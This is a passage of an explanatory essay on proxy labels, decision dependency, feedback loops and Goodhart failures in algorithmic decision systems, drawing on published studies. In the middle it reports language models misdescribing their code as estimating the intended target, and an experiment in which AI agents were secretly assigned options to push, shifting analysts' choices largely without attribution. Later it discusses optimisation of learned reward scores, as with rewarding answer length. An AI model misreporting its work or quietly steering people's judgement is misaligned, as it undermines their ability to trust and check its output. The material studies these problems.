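3. How does that differ from what the people making the decision want to know?

The hospital algorithm's labels reflected the amounts that insurers paid, although the developers intended them to reflect patients' need for care. The hospital had to decide who would gain most from the programme, and it assumed that the people in greatest need would. Replacing cost with chronic conditions closes much of the gap between the label and patients' need, but it still leaves that assumption untested, and some very ill patients may gain little from an extra nurse.

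Tal thinks developers ask the third question least often, and he shows why it matters with a pneumonia model from the 1990s. The researchers wanted to help doctors decide which patients to admit to hospital, and their label was whether the patient died. The deaths were recorded correctly, but an algorithm trained on the data learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors had been treating asthmatics more aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care, and the extra care had kept them alive. Doctors needed to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, which no hospital could record without withholding treatment from asthmatics.

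The first two questions would not have caught this problem, because the answer to both is recorded deaths. Tal calls the remaining gap *target specification bias* and treats it as a broader problem than a poor proxy. Cost and illness are different kinds of thing, so a hospital that uses cost as its label for illness can look for a better one. In the pneumonia case no better record exists, so someone has to estimate what would have happened under equal care.

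### When more information makes the choice worse

When a label is biased, an input that helps a model predict it can do harm. Engineers can therefore introduce harm by giving a model every input they have, which they often do because they expect training to give useless inputs little weight.

Suppose the two invented groups are equally large and equally ill, and one patient from each has five conditions. A model whose only input is the number of conditions predicts $9,000 for both patients, because the average cost is $1,800 per condition. A model that also uses the patient's group predicts $10,000 for one and $8,000 for the other, which are exactly their costs. If the programme admits patients with predicted costs above $8,500, it admits both using the first model but only one using the second, although they are equally ill.

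Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. For the best possible forecasts of the label, adding an input changes the average squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

A − 2B.

A is how much the new input reduces the squared error on the *label*. B is how much the fuller forecast and the true outcome vary together (their covariance) among people who are alike on all the other inputs. The new input helps only if 2B is larger than A.

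In the example, we count each condition as $1,800 of need. Without the group, each cost forecast is off by $1,000, so adding the group reduces the squared error on cost by A = 1,000,000. B is zero because the group adds no information about a patient's need once the number of conditions is known. The squared error on need therefore rises from zero to 1,000,000, the same amount by which the error on cost fell.

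A simpler rule applies if the forecast is linear in the new input. The input should be left out if, among otherwise similar people, it rises with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, or if it is unrelated to the true outcome. Its relationship to the label can be measured from the data, but its relationship to the true outcome is usually a matter of judgement, because nobody has recorded that outcome.

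Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check the answer for the hospital programme because Obermeyer and colleagues had released a synthetic version of their data that includes later health as well as cost. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128 that covered only the patient's current health, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the programme, and also selected more Black patients.

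The commercial algorithm excluded race from the start but used detailed past costs, which can carry some of the same information. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) points out that fitting a separate cost model for each group can make matters worse, even though it might look like a fairness measure. In the invented example, separate models would lead to the same $10,000 and $8,000.

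If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, extra inputs help in the usual way, so none of this is a general argument for models with few inputs. Where the true outcome is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a sample of people. Even a sample too small to train on may show which inputs do harm. If a hospital has the true outcome for everyone, it is more direct to train the model to predict that outcome.

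### Equally defensible labels, different patients

If the hospital accepts that total cost is a poor label, it still has to choose among avoidable costs, chronic conditions and some mixture. It could make a case for each, and its choice determines who gets a place.

For example, a hospital programme might have one place left for two patients, Ana and Ben. The hospital predicts each patient's cost and illness and puts both on a common scale. Ana scores 2.0 for cost and 1.0 for illness, and Ben scores 1.2 and 1.9. If the hospital gives cost a weight of w and illness a weight of 1 − w, Ana's total is 1 + w and Ben's is 1.9 − 0.7w. Ana gets the place if w is above about 0.53, and Ben gets it otherwise. Changing w from 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore give the place to Ana instead of Ben, but the hospital can't decide which weight is right by looking at either patient's health.

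In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) used the released hospital data to test how often a patient's selection depends on the weights given to three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. For nearly 5% of patients, they found one set of weights that would select the patient and another that would not. When they kept to a single label and switched between models almost as accurate as the best one, the decision changed for only about 1% to 2% of patients, depending on the label. A team that tests dozens of models against one label may therefore overlook the choice of label, which can affect more patients.

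Watson-Daniels and colleagues also looked for patients whom every set of weights would select. When there were places for the top 10%, more than half of the patients selected were the same whatever the weights. A hospital can defend selecting these patients without defending its weights. The lower their share, the more the selections depend on a debatable choice of weights, and the researchers suggest that a low share is a reason to deliberate further or to reconsider using a model at all.

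A team can use this freedom deliberately. The researchers searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients and found 95% on chronic conditions and 5% on total costs. The resulting group still accounted for a reasonable share of each of the three outcomes. The manufacturer's index also combined health and cost, so the 84% reduction depends partly on how the researchers and the manufacturer combined the two.

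### If no label is perfect

A developer might object that chronic conditions are a proxy too. A condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, and people who struggle to see a doctor may have more illnesses than diagnoses. If every label is flawed, it may seem unfair to fault one by comparing it with another.

Mhasawade and colleagues analysed the test that Obermeyer and colleagues used, which checks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. They asked whether running this test on labels that result from need, such as spending or hospital visits, can show whether a model passes it for true need, which nobody can observe. They call a label unbiased if it doesn't depend on group among people with equal need.

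| The label is | The model passes on the label | The model fails on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | It may still fail on need, because a noisy label can hide a difference | It fails on need too |
| Biased | It probably fails on need, under some further assumptions | It may pass or fail on need |

So an imperfect label is more useful for finding a problem with a model than for ruling one out. Even a noisy label can be used to find a problem, provided its errors don't depend on the group. This partly reverses when the label is a *cause* of the outcome, as high blood pressure is of strokes. If such a label is unbiased, a model that passes a check against the label would also pass one against the outcome, but a failure is harder to interpret.

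Using the table requires knowing whether a label is biased, which comparing labels can't establish by itself. The hospital algorithm passed when checked against cost but failed when checked against chronic conditions. This could be because cost understates the needs of Black patients, or because the records overstate their illness relative to equally healthy White patients. The second explanation is hard to believe, because blood pressure and laboratory tests were consistent with the diagnoses, and because missed diagnoses would make Black patients look healthier than they are. If diagnoses were missing in this way, the true gap in chronic conditions was wider than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8. This argument requires outside knowledge of the direction in which each measure is likely to be wrong, but not a perfect measure of health.

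Agreement between labels is weaker evidence when the labels share a source. Spending, diagnoses and blood tests are all recorded for people who have seen a doctor. If one group rarely sees a doctor, a model could pass checks against all three labels and still overlook that group's illnesses. A health survey of people who haven't seen a doctor might help, but a fourth label from the same records wouldn't.

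Tal answers the objection with an example from timekeeping. More than a dozen atomic clocks around the world serve as primary standards for the second, and they run at slightly different rates. Metrologists, the scientists of measurement, estimate how far each clock departs from the ideal second and correct for it, so that the clocks give consistent times. An imperfect measure can therefore be useful, but correcting it takes a lot of knowledge. Physicists have a detailed theory of what disturbs a caesium atom, whereas a hospital has no comparable theory of how far a patient's diagnoses fall short of the patient's illnesses. The hospital can therefore often tell which of two labels is worse, but not how wrong the better one is.

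## When decisions change the outcomes a system learns from

Asthmatics looked like low-risk pneumonia patients because doctors had given them extra care. Child-welfare records can mislead in the same way, because they show what happened to families after an agency chose which of them to help. So can job-centre records, which show what people earned after the centre chose whom to train. *Decision dependency* is the effect of such past decisions on the outcomes in the training data. It can reverse a model's ranking even when every record is correct.

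### Families who look safe because they got help

Suppose a county runs a hotline for people worried about a child. After each call, a worker decides whether to send the family a caseworker, and the county records whether anyone reports the family again within six months. Of 200 families, half belong to group A, which responds well to help, and half to group B, which doesn't respond.

| | Risk of a repeat report without help | Risk with help | Families helped | Repeat reports in the records |
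|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 10% | 80 of 100 | 16% |
| Group B | 20% | 20% | 20 of 100 | 20% |

Group A's rate is 16% because 8 of the 80 families who got help had repeat reports, as did 8 of the 20 who didn't. A model trained on these records ranks B above A. If the county trusts the ranking and moves 80 places from A to B, repeat reports rise from 36 to 60.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) set out the error in symbols. X is what the county knows about a family at the time of the call, and Y is the recorded outcome. T is 1 if the family got help and 0 if it didn't. Y(0) is the outcome the family would have without help. The model learned E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among families with the same X, but the hotline worker needs E[Y(0) | X]. For group A, E[Y | X] is 16% and E[Y(0) | X] is 40%.

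Nobody observed Y(0) for the 80 families in group A who got help. The county can still estimate its average under three assumptions:

- *Consistency*: if a family got no help, its recorded outcome is its Y(0). Helping one family also has no effect on another.
- *Conditional ignorability*: among families with the same X, those who got help would have fared the same without it, on average, as those who didn't get it.
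- *Overlap*: every kind of family had some chance of getting no help.

Then

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

Ignorability justifies the first step, and consistency justifies the second. In practice, the county trains its model only on families who got no help. Group A has 20 such families, and 8 of them had a repeat report, which gives the correct 40%.

Another method, inverse-propensity weighting, gives helped families a weight of zero and each unhelped family a weight of 1/p₀(X), where p₀(X) is the probability that a family with characteristics X got no help. In group A, p₀ is 0.2, so each unhelped family counts five times and the 8 repeat reports count as 40 among 100 families.

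The two methods agree here, but they can differ when a simple model has to cover many kinds of family. The unhelped families are mostly those that workers considered safe, and the weights make them resemble the full set of callers. But the weights can become very large. If the county had helped 99 of the 100 families in group A, its estimate would depend on one family counted a hundred times.

Ignorability is the most worrying assumption because the county's data can't be used to test it. Suppose workers withheld help in group A only from the families whose callers sounded calmest, and never recorded how callers sounded. If 3 of those 20 families had a repeat report, both methods would estimate the group's risk at 15%, even if the true average without help were still 40%. Group B would again rank first, even though the analyst had followed the recommended procedure.

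### Language models and the default target

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on three problems: screening child-welfare calls, choosing patients for extra care and choosing people for job training. In each request, they described the data, gave ten example rows and asked for a predictive model with an explanation. They varied the amount of guidance in seven steps and collected 9,240 responses.

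The table shows how often the code used an acceptable method of estimating what the outcome would be without help. Besides the two methods above, the researchers accepted a model trained on everyone, with T as an input, if the code set T to zero when forecasting. "Plain description" means the request explained how help affects outcomes and when staff would use the forecasts, but did not state the target.

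| | Six older models, no guidance | Six older models, plain description | Five newer models, no guidance | Five newer models, plain description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

Requests that spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure raised every figure to 99% or 100%. The newer models can evidently apply the method, mostly as long as the request mentions that help changes outcomes. Without that mention, their success varied widely by setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both got all 30 of their unguided job-training responses right, but on child welfare they got only 24 and 7 right, respectively. The job-training data come from a famous study in the causal inference literature, so Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included discussions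 of the problem from that literature.

Many responses described the problem but left it in the code. Without guidance, the newer models did this in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of health-care responses and 14% of job-training responses. Of those 86 child-welfare responses, 63 explicitly warned that the code did not forecast what would happen without help. This is better than no warning, and arguably a fair answer, since the unguided request never stated the target. But the warning is in the explanation, and the code the county would use still has the problem.

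Older models were worse in this respect. When the request described the setting, 8.1% of their responses claimed to estimate the intended target while using code that didn't, or misdescribed their code, compared with 3.8% without guidance. When the researchers told the models to train only on unhelped cases, few correct responses named any assumption the method depends on (2.4% for older models and 21% for newer ones), so an analyst whose data included the calm-sounding callers would usually have got no warning.

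Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six older models under test, scored the responses. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with its verdict on the code in 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. Nobody ran the code, so the study doesn't measure how far off the forecasts would have been. In the health-care data, under 1% of patients were in the programme, so ignoring its effect would probably change the average forecast little. That task also used cost as its label, a problem that would remain even if a model handled decision dependency perfectly.

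A human analyst could catch the mistake by reading the code, but a study that Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published at Anthropic in October 2026 gives some reason for doubt. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts with experience in causal inference used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to judge whether an advice programme for farmers worked. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. One choice was whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. For each choice, the researchers secretly assigned the agent one option at random and instructed it to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data.

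The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They followed it most often on the productivity measure, at 92%, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Among analysts who had already stated a preference, 60% switched when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

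The agent had less influence on analysts' overall recommendations. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was not statistically significant in the main analysis (one-sided p = 0.069).

The researchers had told the agents to push one of two defensible options, so the experiment doesn't show that experts would accept a wrong target. Only 3 of the 50 analysts who worked with an agent made a serious methodological error, compared with 6 of the 11 who chose to work without one, though those 11 also had less experience on average. The finding about the measure is still relevant to the county, because if an agent treats the recorded outcome as the obvious thing to predict and nobody tells it otherwise, many analysts may adopt that choice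 and later remember it as their own.

### High risk and high benefit

Even with a correct estimate of E[Y(0) | X], the county may give help to families who benefit less from it. Suppose a third group, C, has a 60% risk of a repeat report without help and 55% with it. Ranking by risk without help puts C first, then A, then B. If the county has 100 places, giving them to group C prevents 5 repeat reports, and giving them to group A prevents 30. To choose by benefit, the county would rank families by E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], where Y(1) is the outcome with help.

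*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes this gap the first of seven objections to *predictive optimization*, which it defines as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then deciding something about that individual based on the prediction. The definition includes scoring defendants before trial but not sending police to a district, because that decision concerns a place. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, the researchers examined eight consequential systems and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, whereas usually critics have to demonstrate harm.

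One defence of risk prediction, from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is that some decisions require a forecast but no knowledge of causes. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know the chance of rain, and carrying one won't change the weather. They argue that many policy problems have this form, and their main example is whether a patient should have a hip or knee replacement. Wang and colleagues reply that they have yet to encounter a real policy problem where the best action follows from the forecast alone. The umbrella example works because everyone already knows what an umbrella does in the rain, whereas the county doesn't know what effect its caseworkers have.

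Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang defend prediction by comparing it with the rules it replaces. A typical welfare rule offers help to households below a certain income with a minimum number of children. Officials pick the categories by intuition, interest groups lobby for their own, and hardly anyone tests whether the rule achieves its purpose. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but answer that agencies could test their rules, and that on many tasks a simple points formula, which a clerk can work out by hand, is about as accurate as machine learning. Neither answer shows that rules or caseworkers choose people by how much they would benefit, and a conscientious caseworker with no software may also go to group C first.

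The county may also want to go to group C first. Zhang and Coston note that public employment services face the same choice, between giving priority to jobseekers with the worst prospects and giving it to those whom training would help most. Someone who thinks that the families in the worst position have the strongest claim on help can defend ranking by risk, even though it prevents fewer repeat reports. Risk is also easier to estimate than benefit, which is the difference between two risks, each with its own error. But a county that ranks by risk because its software produces a risk score, rather than for these reasons, may not have noticed that it had a choice.

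Wisconsin ran a large system of this kind from 2012 to 2023. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the risk of dropping out. The state's education department said that the forecasts could lead to help that kept pupils in school. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no instructions for acting on a score and did not systematically record what they did in response, so the records lack T. If a high-scoring pupil graduates, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or a teacher stepped in. Neither of the county's two methods would work here, because both depend on identifying the pupils who got no help.

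In 2023, Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated nearly a decade of Wisconsin's data. The scores accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out, but the researchers could not rule out that the system had no effect on graduation rates. They also argued that targeting help by school and district could work as well as using individual scores, because a pupil's surroundings accounted for so much of the risk.

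Early warning systems have done better elsewhere. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from Ann-Marie Faria and colleagues (2017) that these systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Such an experiment tests the warning together with the school's response, so a good result is a reason to adopt both. It doesn't show that the pupils at highest risk gained most, or that a simple rule about falling grades would have been less effective.

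### Patrols that produce their own records

The decisions described so far distorted the records before the model existed. A deployed model also makes decisions, and when engineers retrain it, they use the results of those decisions as training data.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 how this could happen with PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur. PredPol gives each area a background crime rate and temporarily raises the forecast there after each recorded incident, much as an earthquake model predicts aftershocks. They simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California, with police records as the input and a synthetic population of drug users built from public health surveys. The program kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved far from where the surveys suggested drug crime was.

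*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a model simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime, but the records begin with 6 incidents in North and 4 in South.

1. Each morning, one officer goes to a district chosen at random, with odds that match the recorded incidents. On day one, the chance of North is 60%.
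2. Wherever the officer goes, the chance of coming across a crime is the same.
3. If the officer finds one, it goes into the records. A find in North raises North's share to 7 of 11, or 64%. A find in South lowers it to 6 of 11, or 55%.
4. The next morning's odds use the new share.

After one find, North's average share is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, which is 60% again. Nothing in the procedure moves it towards the true figure of 50%. As the records accumulate, each new incident matters less, and the share settles down. The final share is random and depends on the starting counts and early luck. It follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. About two times in three it lies between 45% and 75%, and about one time in four South ends up with more patrols than North. If the officer had tossed a fair coin each morning, North's share of the records would have approached 50%.

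When crime rates differ, the model behaves differently. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to North and 11% of visits to South. If North gets a share x of the visits, its share of new incidents is

10x / (10x + 11(1 − x)),

which is smaller than x for any x between 0 and 1. North's share of the records therefore tends to fall, the officer visits it less, and the share falls further. In the long run, South gets all the patrols, although its crime rate is only a tenth higher.

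"In the long run" needs care because the result holds only in the limit. If the districts start with equal records and we ignore chance, North's share falls to 10% only when South has 9¹¹ (about 31 billion) times the records it started with, which no police force will reach. The share falls faster if the districts differ more in crime, or if the system discards old incidents and so has fewer records to outweigh.

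In the Oakland data, the neighbourhood with the most records had 609 incidents and a randomly chosen one had 7, but estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.36 in the second. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols, with each old record having a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Matching patrols to drug use would have sent 61% of them to the first neighbourhood, but the model converged on sending 100% there. When they compared the first neighbourhood with the one that had the second-highest count, the matching share was 57% and the model again converged on 100%.

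These runs used only crimes that officers discovered themselves. Residents also report crimes, and those reports don't depend on where the police went that day. When the researchers gave both sources equal weight, the model's final figure was still wrong but much closer. For the two busiest neighbourhoods, their formulas imply about 60%, when the correct figure is 57%. The loop should therefore be weaker for burglary, which victims often report, than for drug use. This assumes that people in every neighbourhood are equally willing to call the police, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they aren't.

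They repair the program by discarding some of the discovered incidents before it processes them. If officers go to North on 90% of days, 90% of the incidents they discover there are discarded, along with 10% of those they discover in South. If the two districts have equal crime, the program then adds incidents from each at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. This is closely related to the county's weighting, which counted a family more heavily if similar families seldom went without help. Here, the incidents that get more weight are those found where officers seldom go.

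With the repair, the simple model settled on the correct shares. The researchers also applied the repair to PredPol's inputs, leaving the program unchanged, and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The patrol shares fluctuated wildly from run to run without the repair but stayed around the right values with it, though still with a lot of noise. These results all come from simulations, and the repair depends on officers discovering crime in proportion to how much there is. If they search people more readily in North, the program will still overestimate North's crime. If they never go to South, there are no incidents to weight, just as the county could learn nothing about a kind of family that it always helped.

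### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the policing model, patrols change the crime records but not crime itself. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that gives teenagers a driving licence if a model predicts they will have few accidents. Those who get a licence then believe they are safe drivers and drive less carefully. Similarly, a social media feed that learns from angry replies may get more of them.

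Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ with the lowest average loss on data from a fixed distribution D:

R(θ) = E over z ~ D of ℓ(z; θ).

Here z is one case, such as a borrower and whether the loan was repaid, and ℓ is the loss. If the model affects the cases, the distribution depends on θ as well, and the quantity of interest is the *performative risk*:

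PR(θ) = E over z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining on that data changes nothing. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. A stable model can be far from an optimal one.

Suppose a lender forecasts the same chance of default for all its borrowers and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. Higher interest makes repayment harder, and in this example the true chance of default is 10% plus 0.7 times the forecast. The lender begins with a forecast of zero and sees 10% of borrowers default. It retrains and forecasts 10%, and defaults rise to 17%. Retraining again raises them to about 22%. After enough rounds, the forecast reaches 33%, a third of borrowers default, and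 retraining no longer changes the forecast. An auditor who then compares forecasts with outcomes will find that they match.

The lender's first forecast was better than the stable one, even by the lender's own measure. For a true chance of default p and a forecast f, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². At the stable point, this error is about 0.22. With a forecast of zero, 10% of borrowers default and the error is 0.10. The zero forecast is ten percentage points too low, but it keeps interest down, so most borrowers repay and their behaviour is easy to predict. It is the performatively optimal model in this example, but retraining on fresh data always moves the lender away from it.

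The optimal model isn't always better for borrowers than the stable one, because performative risk measures only forecast error. If the 0.7 were 0.9, a forecast of certain default would come true for everyone, and the error would be zero. The stable and optimal models would then be the same, and every borrower would default. An engineer who minimises performative risk has accounted for the feedback but still has to ask whether forecast error was the right objective.

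Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function curves steeply enough. In the lender's case, each round of retraining multiplies the forecasts' distance from the stable point by 0.7, so the forecasts settle. If that factor were above 1, the forecasts would rise until everyone defaulted.

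Finding the optimal model is harder, because the lender has to know how borrowers would respond to interest rates it has never charged. If it always charges what its model recommends, its records can't show this. The lender could find out by offering similar borrowers slightly different rates at random, but it would be deliberately mispricing some loans.

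## What optimisation does to things the objective does not mention

The lender did harm because borrowers reacted to its forecasts. A system can also do harm when nobody reacts to it and it measures its objective perfectly. Time, money and attention are limited, so a system that keeps raising one quantity must eventually take resources from something else, and its score doesn't fall when it takes them from things its objective doesn't mention.

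### A feed with four valued attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this idea. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that a person values. The person's utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The person gives a machine a proxy for U that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

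Their example is a social media feed. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Because revenue is easy to measure while well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designer includes only revenue and interaction quality in the proxy.

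Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts in chronological order, which gives it plenty of diversity and well-being. The machine then raises revenue and quality together.

| State (revenue, quality, diversity, well-being) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide to utility up to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state. After that, utility falls while the proxy keeps rising. Nearly a third of the fall comes in the last step, which adds only 1% to the proxy. The numbers are invented, and only measurements can show whether any real feed follows such a curve.

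Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem concerns the end of this process. If the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it mentions, and the machine's path settles at a state s\*, then

s\*ₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned attribute k.

If diversity ended up above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some room under the constraint, which the machine could use to raise revenue. The new state would be possible and have a higher proxy value, so the machine had not finished optimising. This proof holds whatever search method the machine uses.

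This does not always lower utility. If the feed had started at (3, 3, 3, 3), the same machine would have raised utility from 12 to 14.1.

### Losses without a limit

The floor at zero limits the damage to the feed. To see what happens without one, take two attributes, a and b, with

exp(a) + exp(b) ≤ 2,

a utility of a + b, and a proxy that mentions only a. The starting point, (0, 0), is the best possible state and has a utility of 0. Raising a to 0.5 pushes b down to about −1.05, so utility falls to about −0.5. When a reaches 0.69, b is about −5.1 and utility is about −4.4. The proxy can never quite reach 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), but each tiny step towards it costs more than the last, and utility falls without limit.

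Their second theorem gives the condition for this. Call optimisation *u-costly* if it ends with utility at or below some level u. The set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u if and only if, for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B. In words, if the compactness condition holds, a low enough floor under any one unmentioned attribute lets the machine make things as bad as you like.

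A set of states is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. Here, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The condition excludes trade-offs that stay worthwhile however far they are taken. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, gives an example in which x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Every unit moved from x to y adds one to utility, however low x has sunk, so maximising the proxy also maximises utility. Such cases are probably unusual, because a further unit of most things is worth less than the one before, or requires giving up more to get it.

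### What is wrong with a proxy?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it *value capture* when a simple metric replaces a richer value, and objects that the metric distorts the value. Neth agrees, but points out that every proxy leaves something out by definition, and that people need proxies when the real thing is too complicated to measure. Neth instead asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

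Neth doesn't think compactness answers it. The condition is too weak, because it can hold when a floor stops the damage in time, as it did for the feed that started at (3, 3, 3, 3). It is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. If u is that lowest value, the set above contains every state that meets the constraint, including states with arbitrarily low attributes, so it isn't compact. But proxies can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

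Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor. When it holds, maximising the proxy never produces a best possible state. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor at the start, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. When it holds, maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing.

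The feed at (5, 5, 5, 5) meets both conditions. With diversity at zero, the other three attributes can total at most 17.3, which is less than 20. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the feed fails Actual Balance, since 17.3 is more than 16, but the proxy still does net harm because it drives two attributes to zero, not just one. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary.

A more basic objection is that there may be no "true utility" for a proxy to miss. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function, and concludes that any approach based purely on maximising will eventually fail. Neth's conditions avoid much of this objection because they don't require a utility function. Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states, and Actual Balance needs only a possibly incomplete ordering of states from better to worse.

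Neth argues that these theorems create a dilemma for decision theory. A utility function that captures what matters is too complicated to write down, but maximising one simple enough to write down goes wrong if it's done for long enough. Neth applies the point to GDP, cost-benefit analysis and the metrics effective altruists use. The theorems don't show how soon the harm arrives, which is a serious limitation, and Neth accepts that maximising a proxy can improve things in the short run.

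### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

A proxy can fail even if it omits nothing. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which proxies fail, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a score is the true value plus luck, the highest scorers tend to be lucky as well as good. When value and luck are both normally distributed around zero with the same variance, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Choosing by score still helps, but the expected gain is smaller than the difference in scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes this as the easiest kind of failure to beat because statistics can correct for it.

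That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if very large errors are much more common than very large true values, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower true values.

*Extremal* failure happens when strong selection leads to states unlike those in which the relationship between proxy and utility was observed. Someone may have fitted a straight line to a curve, which works only over the usual range. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built for and the gauge reads too low. The feed fits this category best, because its proxy and utility diverge only after (5, 5, 5, 5).

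In *causal* failure, the intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who changes the marks in a register raises the measure without affecting what pupils have learned. Someone who plans a wind farm from old wind speeds may find that the windmills have slowed the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for language models. If long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are long, a model trained to score answers may learn to reward length. A system that optimises the score will then write longer answers that are no better.

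*Adversarial* failure needs a second party with its own goals, such as the burglars who confessed to crimes they hadn't committed or the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras because the British paid for dead ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when a system optimises a learned score too hard, but its models weren't capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately. The paper therefore warns against extrapolating its results to models that are.

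### Mentioning everything is not enough

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy may not fix it, because the proxy can still trade them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* examines proxies that have this flaw but rise with every attribute people value. Some proxy of this kind will push utility down to a level η or below exactly when a state with a utility of η or less lies on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls.

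In the feed, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier and has a utility of 10. The proxy

2 × revenue² + quality² + diversity² + well-being²

rises with all four attributes and is highest at exactly that state. It mentions everything the designer values and still does worse than the proxy that left out half of it, which ended at 14.1.

A small error in a single weight can be just as damaging. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that slightly reward something that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose the delivery planner earns 100 points for each completed 100-minute round, and someone adds 5 points for each minute a fully loaded van stands ready at the depot. Completing rounds earns about 1 point a minute and standing ready earns 5, so the planner scores highest by keeping the loaded van at the depot.

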